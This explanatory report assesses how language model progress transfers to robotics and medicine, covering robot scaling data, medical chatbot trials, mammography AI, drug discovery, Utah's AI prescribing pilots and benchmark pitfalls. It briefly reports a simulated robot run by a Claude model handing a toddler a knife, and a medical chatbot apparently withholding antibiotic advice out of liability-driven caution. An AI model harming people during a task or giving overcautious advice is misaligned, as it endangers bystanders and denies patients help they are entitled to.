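One company raised its success rates by about that much in five months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described models trained on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling. Their error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. More data also raised success rates on real robots.

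In April 2026 Generalist introduced GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Average success on a selection of tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, rose from 64% to 99%, with about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist had not quite doubled its training data. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent, that increase would have cut failures only from 36% to about 30%. Most of the gain probably came from the other changes Generalist lists, including more computing, better training methods and reinforcement learning. A forecaster who extrapolated from the amount of data alone would have been far too pessimistic about these tasks. But the tasks were fairly narrow, and Generalist says GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried.

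GEN-1 suggests that training methods can also carry over. Generalist trained it from scratch on recordings of physical activity, so the main thing it shares with language models is the method of training a large network on a huge and varied dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that models without web pretraining did badly, but those models were trained on far less movement data than GEN-1.

Other companies report similar trends. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and found that prediction error fell steadily with more data and larger models. The model's success at tasks such as putting shoes away in unfamiliar homes also rose, according to a Chinese news report (三北, 2026, *小米扔深水炸弹*). Precise work may need much more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that for tasks such as inserting a peg, the number of demonstrations needed grows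 faster than exponentially as the permitted error shrinks toward a limit.

### What a lower prediction error implies

Prediction error is easy to measure because a computer can calculate it from recordings. Testing a robot takes more work because a person has to spend time on it and put everything back after each attempt. Companies therefore often publish prediction error, and forecasters need to know how it relates to the robot's success at tasks.

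A small drop in the error rate can make a robot much more likely to succeed at a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 movements, and each has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The robot succeeds 37% of the time. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady progress in prediction can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on the task.

A model's error in predicting recorded actions can also fall without the robot succeeding more often. The demonstrator's preceding actions in a recording are always correct, but a robot has to continue from its own mistakes, which can lead it into situations that no recording contains.

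Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared prediction error on demonstrations with success in 930 attempts by a cheap robot arm to put a ball in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations each. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Across kinds, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, because the arm almost never left its starting position. The demonstrator always moved, so a test on demonstrations could not reveal that fault.

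The reversal arose partly because Cowling had to measure error over different lengths of time for different policies. But two policies that he measured over the same length of time had nearly identical errors, and they succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. That gap came almost entirely from how often the arm started. This was one task on one arm, so error may track success more closely on other robots. A falling error is still good evidence that a particular model is learning. But a forecaster should look for success rates on real robots, such as those Generalist and Xiaomi reported, before using error to forecast laundry robots.

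### The robot data gap

There is no stock of robot data comparable to the text available for training language models. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text exist. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Comparing robot data with text requires an assumption about how many tokens an hour of movement equals. A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, assumes one useful token per video frame and ten frames a second. At that rate, GEN-1's 500,000 hours equal about 18 billion tokens, which is about a seventeenth of GPT-3's training data and less than a hundredth of the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2. Matching Llama 2 would take about 56 million hours of data, or more than a century of collection at Generalist's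 November 2025 rate of about 10,000 hours a week.

Robot data collection is speeding up. Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours in a year for π0. By September 2026, 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026) mentioned a scaling result at one million hours for another robot model, Dyna-2. The number of tokens each frame is worth is also a guess. If it were ten rather than one, the gap would be ten times smaller.

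Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data. A person moves the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The recordings match what the robot's body can do, but each hour of recording requires a robot and a trained operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

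Recording people is cheaper than recording robots. Generalist collects its pretraining data with devices that people wear while they work, and Xiaomi uses handheld grippers. Ordinary video is even easier to obtain, but it doesn't show what forces a hand applied or how a robot with different joints should copy the movement. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that one team trained a model on 50,000 hours of first-person video labelled with hand movements, then trained it further on robot data. The model succeeded on 92% of tasks in tidy simulated scenes and 69% when the scenes varied at random, so its failure rate nearly quadrupled. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars paying people to film their chores. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a sixfold rise in robots' success at chores after one month, so they had previously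 succeeded at most 17% of the time.

Simulation can generate practice far faster than real robots can, but friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) concludes that simulations remain useful but need extensive real-world data for calibration. That limits how much they can help train robots to do laundry, since a shirt can crumple in countless ways.

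Combining robot data with simulation and human video could close much of the gap. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that collecting enough data to match Llama 2 would take 70,000 robot-years, allowing for breaks and repetitive data. It divides this by 1,000 robots, then by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gives 0.7 years. The last division is too generous, because if each robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data rather than 100. The project would then take a little over three years. The post estimates the cost at around a billion dollars, which several companies could afford. It is still uncertain whether the three kinds of data can substitute for one another.

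### Could frontier models bypass the data gap?

All these estimates assume that robots will keep learning mainly from recordings of movement. ameliakmichael argues that frontier models might make much of that data unnecessary. They could control robots themselves, or direct simpler policies that handle the movements. They could also build far more realistic simulations, infer the forces and movements missing from existing video, or invent training methods that need less data. Robotics could then improve suddenly after the release of a strong enough language model, and a forecast extrapolated from robot scaling laws would underestimate the speed of progress.

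Some knowledge of the physical world may come only from physical experience. A model may not be able to predict how a wet sleeve will slide through a gripper if it has learned only from text and from video that doesn't record force. ameliakmichael takes this possibility seriously, and notes that coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics despite being very useful in related fields.

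General models have now overtaken specialised ones on Playground's index, which gives the bypass argument more support. This evidence is strongest for slow tasks, in which a robot arm can wait for the model's output. But if labs achieved the gains by training their models on robot tasks, the models only partly bypassed the need for robot data.

There is less evidence for the other routes. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. This would reduce the need for real-world practice, but it would still require a large amount of demonstration data at the start. Figure would have little reason to spend a billion dollars on new recordings if it could already learn enough from existing video.

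Both sides should probably distinguish robot data from other physical data. For GEN-1, Generalist needed only about an hour of robot data per task, but it first needed half a million hours of data from people handling objects. For delicate work such as folding clothes, the reply therefore looks stronger than the bypass argument. The best evidence against the reply would be a robot that learned in a simulation built by a frontier model, then folded laundry in real homes without new recordings of people or robots.

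## How much language model progress carries over to medicine

Most of a doctor's appointment is conversation. The patient describes a pain, the doctor asks questions and writes notes, and often the only physical result is a prescription. A language model can do much of this without the recordings of movement that robots need. Reading a mammogram, developing a drug and removing a gallbladder depend on much more than conversation, so a forecaster should estimate separately how much language model progress carries over to each.

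### Four kinds of medical AI

| Kind | Example | Does a better language model help? | What else limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and advising in text | Suggesting diagnoses from a patient's description | Yes, almost immediately | How well patients and doctors use the advice |
| Reading images | Marking suspicious areas on a mammogram | Only somewhat, because the systems with the best evidence are specialised | The supply of labelled scans |
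| Discovering drugs | Choosing a protein to act on and designing a molecule | Yes, in the laboratory stages | Trials in people |
| Acting on patients | Renewing a prescription, operating | Yes for prescribing, much less for surgery | Legal permission and, for surgery, the robot |

Many products belong in two rows. An online clinic's chatbot might diagnose an infection and then prescribe an antibiotic. A forecast for that product should follow whichever part is likely to take longer, which here is probably the prescribing.

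### What language models can do alone

Medical advice in text improves as fast as language models do because it uses the same models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86% of 1,273 exam questions correctly. Exams like this leave little room for better models to show improvement.

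Consultations are harder than exams because the model has to get the relevant facts out of the patient. In May, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared AI systems with primary care doctors in 120 simulated online appointments. The doctors equalled or beat the best system, AI co-clinician, on every measure. They scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, against 73% for the AI, and the gaps in empathy and in taking a thorough history were larger. In August, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reported pilot results for AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. In video consultations with patient actors, AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis, and the doctors scored 76.2%.

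Those results can't establish a trend over the three months, because the studies tested different systems with different marking schemes, and the August pilot used automated marking.

AMIE has also talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic who chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched every conversation, ready to interrupt. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and had put it first in 56%. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as good as the clinicians', but they found the clinicians' treatment plans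 more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. When the system became slow after 50 patients, the team switched to a smaller general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can therefore improve a system like AMIE by switching to a better general model. For this kind of medical AI, the lag behind language models can be close to zero, at least at the test-result stage.

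The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. When something has not happened in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3%. The clinic had also screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

A model can do very well on exams and still be unsafe for deciding who needs emergency care. Emergencies seem to be a weak point for at least one widely used product, ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. The tool recognised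 classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergency cases. For instance, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

### What happens when people use the models

A model can help a patient only if somebody gives it the right information and acts on its answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether ordinary people can do this. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

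When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out details the model needed, or failed to pick the right suggestion from its reply. On their own, the models chose the right place to seek care in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

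A forecaster who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have overestimated how well the public could use these models. They date from 2024, however, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

Doctors don't automatically get the full benefit of a language model either, despite having more training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access closed only about an eighth of that gap.

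Clinicians seem to gain more of the AI's advantage when they have a better way of working with it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians used a system built for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so the clinicians gained roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage. Both trials used written cases rather than patients.

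People partway through medical training may gain the most. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomised 68 students. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The Oxford participants knew even less medicine and gained nothing, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the students' gain. The students probably also knew enough to recognise a good answer.

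Help from a model also creates a new kind of error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions from 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. Accuracy rose overall, but the physicians also relied on the model when it was wrong. A more accurate model would cause fewer of these errors, so this benefit of language model progress should carry over to medicine even if doctors' habits stay the same.

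### Effects that don't depend on a better model

Several trials found large effects from changing how people use a model without changing the model. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave US adults one of two kinds of chatbot, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to help them prepare for a medical appointment. One had minimal instructions, while the other followed a set sequence that included asking about the patient's situation, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 people. Among those who answered the survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the structured chatbot, compared with 57.0% after the basic one.

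The instructions alone produced that gain of nearly 17 points. But feeling prepared is a modest outcome, and patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations.

The person who receives the chatbot's output also matters. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 2,069 patients in two Chinese hospitals. Patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, alone or with staff support, or saw the specialist as usual. PreA took the patient's history and sent the specialist a report. Patients who used PreA alone were more satisfied than those who received usual care, and their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. The researchers detected no change in the doctors' clinical decisions.

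In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the advice to patients instead. In a trial covering more than 10,000 visits at another Chinese hospital, they offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those patients used it, but the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points from 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, it reduced their prescription rate by about 27 points and raised their testing rate by about 16. Patients with access reported lower satisfaction and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though these survey results were imprecise.

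Chen and colleagues trace the shift to the chatbot's caution. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time, but antibiotics only 7.8% of the time. They argue that developers train models this way partly to avoid legal liability. If they are right, a new company policy on medical advice could suddenly change what happens in the clinic, while a more capable model might not. Forecasts based on capability trends would miss the effect of such a policy.

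### Whether patients get better

The best evidence on how language models affect patients' health comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. The tool shows green if it finds no concern, yellow if it has advice the officer can choose to read, and red if it interrupts the officer with a warning.

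*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients were slightly less likely to say eight days later that they weren't feeling better (3.8% against 4.3%), but that difference could be chance, and about 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call.

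In the first weeks of using the tool, treatment errors at Penda fell by only about 4%. After Penda coached clinicians and refined when the warnings appeared, the reduction reached 13% with the same underlying model.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

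After adjusting for differences between clinicians and for the uneven spread of the two groups' patients across clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw figures, which lack these adjustments, make the tool look slightly harmful. The adjusted results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

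Better care on paper probably led to so little change in health for two reasons. Nearly all the patients recovered within two weeks anyway, so even a perfect tool could have prevented failure in only about 2% of them. The officers also often disregarded good advice. Reviewers judged about 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. A better model could improve the remaining 8% of warnings, but getting clinicians to act on the good ones would probably matter more.

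Trials also test models that are out of date by the time the results appear. *Nature Medicine* accepted the Penda trial in June 2026, nearly a year after its last patient enrolled, and by then OpenAI had released much stronger models than GPT-4o. A disappointing result may therefore underestimate what a current system would achieve. But a stronger model doesn't make small benefits easier to detect. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. A forecast such as "a randomised trial will show by 2028 that AI advice reduces deaths in primary care" is therefore much less likely to come true than a forecast that AI advice will be good enough to reduce those deaths.

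Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test of conversational AI with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. The test should be more informative than the Boston study, which had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE.

### Reading images

AI systems that read scans have mostly improved separately from language models. A developer typically trains a specialised system on thousands of scans that have labels, such as whether a biopsy later found cancer. Training a language model on more text doesn't produce more of these labelled scans. The labels are slow to collect because it can take years to learn whether a normal-looking scan really was normal. Developers also need scans from many hospitals, because a system may perform worse on images from a scanner or a group of patients missing from its training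 data. Progress on one task may not help much with another, since a system trained to find breast cancer has learned little about broken wrists.

MASAI, a very large trial in Sweden, tested an AI system for breast cancer screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity*, developers had trained, validated and tested the system on more than 200,000 mammograms. Recruitment began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the recent surge in language models did not contribute to the system.

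The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored the cancer risk of each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 still went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

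Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%. According to epocrates, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly given the all-clear, with or without AI support.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are tumours that the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

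The group screened with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every 4,800 women. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse than standard screening, and it did so convincingly. The evidence that AI support reduces interval cancers is weaker, since only about 82 women in the AI group had one, compared with about 93 in the standard group.

MASAI is stronger evidence of real-world performance than anything yet available for medical chatbots. But a radiologist read every scan, so the trial is little help in predicting when AI will read mammograms alone.

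General models can now interpret images too, which could link this field more closely to language models. Their vision still seems to trail their reasoning. In the August video pilot, AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis but 70.4% for perception and examination. The doctors also scored lower for perception and examination, at 55.0%, so some of the difficulty probably comes from examining people over video. Vision was also the weaker component in the robot experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

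For now, a forecaster should base predictions about scan reading on the track record of specialised systems. The strongest reason to change that approach would be a general model that beat them on scans from hospitals new to both. General models overtook specialised ones on Playground's robot index within a few months, so the same could happen in scan reading with little warning.

### Discovering drugs

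To develop a drug, researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals before starting trials in people. AI can speed up the choice of target by searching biological data and published research, and it can propose molecules for chemists to make. Language models help with some of this, alongside specialised systems that work with protein structures and chemical formulas. Language models can also draft trial plans and documents for regulators.

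*AI Meets IPF*, a post about a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, credits the company's AI platforms with shortening early drug development. But the trials and approval that follow took a median of 8.3 years for the drugs that Brown and colleagues studied, and a faster start doesn't shorten them. If finding and preparing a drug normally took four years and AI cut this to one, the whole process would take 9.3 years instead of 12.3, a saving of about a quarter.

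A better model might help researchers find suitable patients or choose a better dose, but if a disease progresses slowly, they still have to wait just as long to see whether patients improve or get worse.

AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) collects results for molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies.

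| Trial phase | Successes | Success rate | Approximate 95% range | Compared with the industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69% to 96% | Well above |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% | About the same |

One plausible explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules but not at understanding disease. How well people tolerate a drug in Phase 1 depends heavily on its chemistry, but in Phase 2 even a well-designed molecule will fail to help patients if it targets the wrong protein. Ten Phase 2 results are far too few to settle this, as the range in the table shows. Companies may also have started with safer, better-known targets, which would raise their success rate without any contribution from AI.

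Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more demanding test. The disease gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) credits AI with identifying the target, a protein called TNIK, and helping to design the molecule. So if rentosertib works, it will be evidence that AI can help with the biology as well as the chemistry.

The early results for rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, were promising but uncertain. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that the trial had 71 patients. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day.

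AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that capacity fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. With so few patients in each group, a handful of unusual cases could account for much of the difference between the groups.

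Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, 13 months after publishing those results. Chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) that rentosertib would be the first drug of its kind if it outperforms standard care and changes the course of the disease. At the median Phase 3 lengths given earlier, 1.9 and 3.8 years, the trial would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and a regulator would still have to review the results. Progress in language models during those years should barely change the date. It also shouldn't much change the chance of success, because the molecule is already fixed.

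### Acting on patients

Prescribing doesn't require a robot, and in simple cases it is close to what language models already do. The main obstacle is the law, which generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has shown that a government can quickly remove that obstacle for a narrow use.

Utah signed an agreement with the health technology company Doctronic in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the agreement in January and called the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. Doctronic's AI assesses requests to renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions and sends those it approves straight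 to the pharmacy, for a $4 fee. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* describes the pilot as a 12-month demonstration in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported. Both pilots reduce physicians' involvement in stages. The Doctronic figures below come from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore.

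| Physician's role | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription first | First 250 in each drug class | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each decision afterwards | No such stage | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | About 10%, chosen at random | Weekly |

These early checks can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same 3/n rule as before. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 renewals. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, physicians would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding an error. Because only 10% are sampled after the first 250, a drug class would need nearly 28,000 renewals to reach that number of reviews. The pilots are good evidence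 that authorisation can come quickly, but they can't yet show these systems are as safe as doctors.

Utah also reversed the usual order of the stages by authorising Doctronic's system on a trial basis and using the pilot to collect evidence on its performance in the field. A forecaster who assumes that authorisation must wait for a successful field trial would underestimate the probability of pilots like this. But the agreement covers only one company, and its relief from Utah's rules doesn't apply in other states. The agreement should therefore raise the probability that another state will allow some AI prescribing by the end of 2027 much more than the probability that AI will write a tenth of US prescriptions by then.

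A language model can help to plan an operation or explain it to the patient, but a robot that cuts and stitches faces the same problems with motor control and missing data on force as one that folds laundry. A surgical robot also can't learn by trial and error on patients, because if it cuts an artery it may have only seconds to repair it. Forecasts for autonomous surgery should therefore start from robots' success rates on delicate physical tasks, then add time for clinical trials and authorisation.

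## Using benchmarks in robotics and medicine

Two benchmarks can give very different impressions of the same field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI progress, reports that robots score 89.4% on RLBench, a set of 18 short jobs such as stacking items, after learning from 100 demonstrations of each. They score about 12% on a set of long household chores. Both sets are simulated, although the survey's summary calls the chores "real household tasks". A forecaster needs to know what each benchmark can predict before using its score.

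### Five checks before tracking a benchmark

1. Does the benchmark resemble the forecast event? A benchmark for the laundry question should use ordinary clothes and unfamiliar homes, with nobody steering the robot. Results from a different setting can mislead. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five Claude models through six everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.
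2. Is there room to improve? If every system scores near 0% or near 100%, real progress hardly moves the score. Partial credit helps at the low end.
3. Could developers have trained on the test? Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities those scores are supposed to measure. Hidden questions and new rooms for every test make this harder.
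4. Are there enough trials? A robot score often rests on ten or 20 attempts per task.
5. Do scores from different dates measure the same thing? The tasks, the scoring rule and the help a system gets should all stay fixed.

A forecaster can easily get the fifth check wrong with RoboDojo. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with both simulated and real robots. In October, Leiphone's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 on a version called RoboDojo-Agent, where the leading system scored 46.58. The one-in-ten success rate that Playground reported in November for the hardest real-robot tasks comes from another version, RoboDojo-RC. Putting these numbers on one chart would falsely show a collapse in performance.

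The first check matters most. A forecaster can allow for a small sample by widening the range around a score, but running more trials doesn't fix a benchmark that tests the wrong task.

### Simulated suites and real-robot comparisons

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. On one group of tasks in RoboLab, a simulated suite from Nvidia, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 142 of 420 attempts, while its older model, π0, succeeded in 27 of 420. Chance can't explain a gap that large over so many attempts. RoboLab's rankings also correlate strongly with rankings from tests on real robots, so it seems reasonably good at showing which model is better. It is much less reliable for predicting how often a robot will succeed in a home, where cameras are noisy and objects slip.

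Developers can also pick the simulations that suit them. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that many are available, each with quirks that favour certain methods. A forecaster should therefore choose a benchmark before seeing the results, and keep following it even when a company announces a better score on another one.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares models on real robots at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two models one after the other without knowing which they are, and records which did better. A statistical model then turns the results of many such comparisons into a ranking.

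To check the ranking, Atreya and colleagues ran all seven models on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. The ranking from 612 paired comparisons matched these results better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. Varying the scenes seems to have mattered more than keeping conditions identical.

A RoboArena rating only measures how a model compares with other models. In June 2026 the top two models had 1,924 and 1,881 points, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. On the usual chess-style scale, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. It would take roughly 250 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even match. A model can also win 56% of comparisons while failing at most of the tasks, if its rival does slightly worse.

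RoboArena also depends on honest evaluators. Teams that test other people's models earn the right to have their own tested. Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had not studied what would happen if evaluators tried to distort the results. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026), Pertsch, one of the maintainers, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" without naming a team, and said that the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which also names no teams, adds that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons.

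Unfinished comparisons can bias the results even if nobody cheats, because evaluators may be more likely to abandon some kinds of trial than others. Publishing every attempt would make this easier to spot. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a plan to do this with more than 100 robots, 140 environments and 10,000 hours of testing. Until RoboColosseum has results, a forecaster can use RoboArena to judge which models lead, ignoring those with few comparisons.

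### Household chores, from 12% to late 2026

The 12% figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which used a simulation benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K. Its designers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do and built 1,000 activities from the answers. Robots have to move around a simulated home and complete many steps in order. Teams could train on demonstrations of the challenge tasks, and the final test used new versions of those tasks. The best team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. Its Q-score, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes, was about 26%, so its robot often got partway through a chore.

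Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review for Epoch AI gives a more hopeful picture. The ratings below use the five-category scale described earlier.

| Task | Rating | Reliability and speed | New places and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists; close to human speed | Handles a wide variety of items, but in a workplace designed around the robot |
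| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reports 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans; five to ten times slower than a person, or more | Folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job; Figure's loads large dishes but not cutlery | Some wiping and tidying in new homes |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions the planks and a person does the screwing | None shown |

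The two sources differ partly because BEHAVIOR averages a team's results over many long chores, while Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot at each task. BEHAVIOR is therefore more useful to a family that wants one robot to do everything, while their review is more useful to a laundry company.

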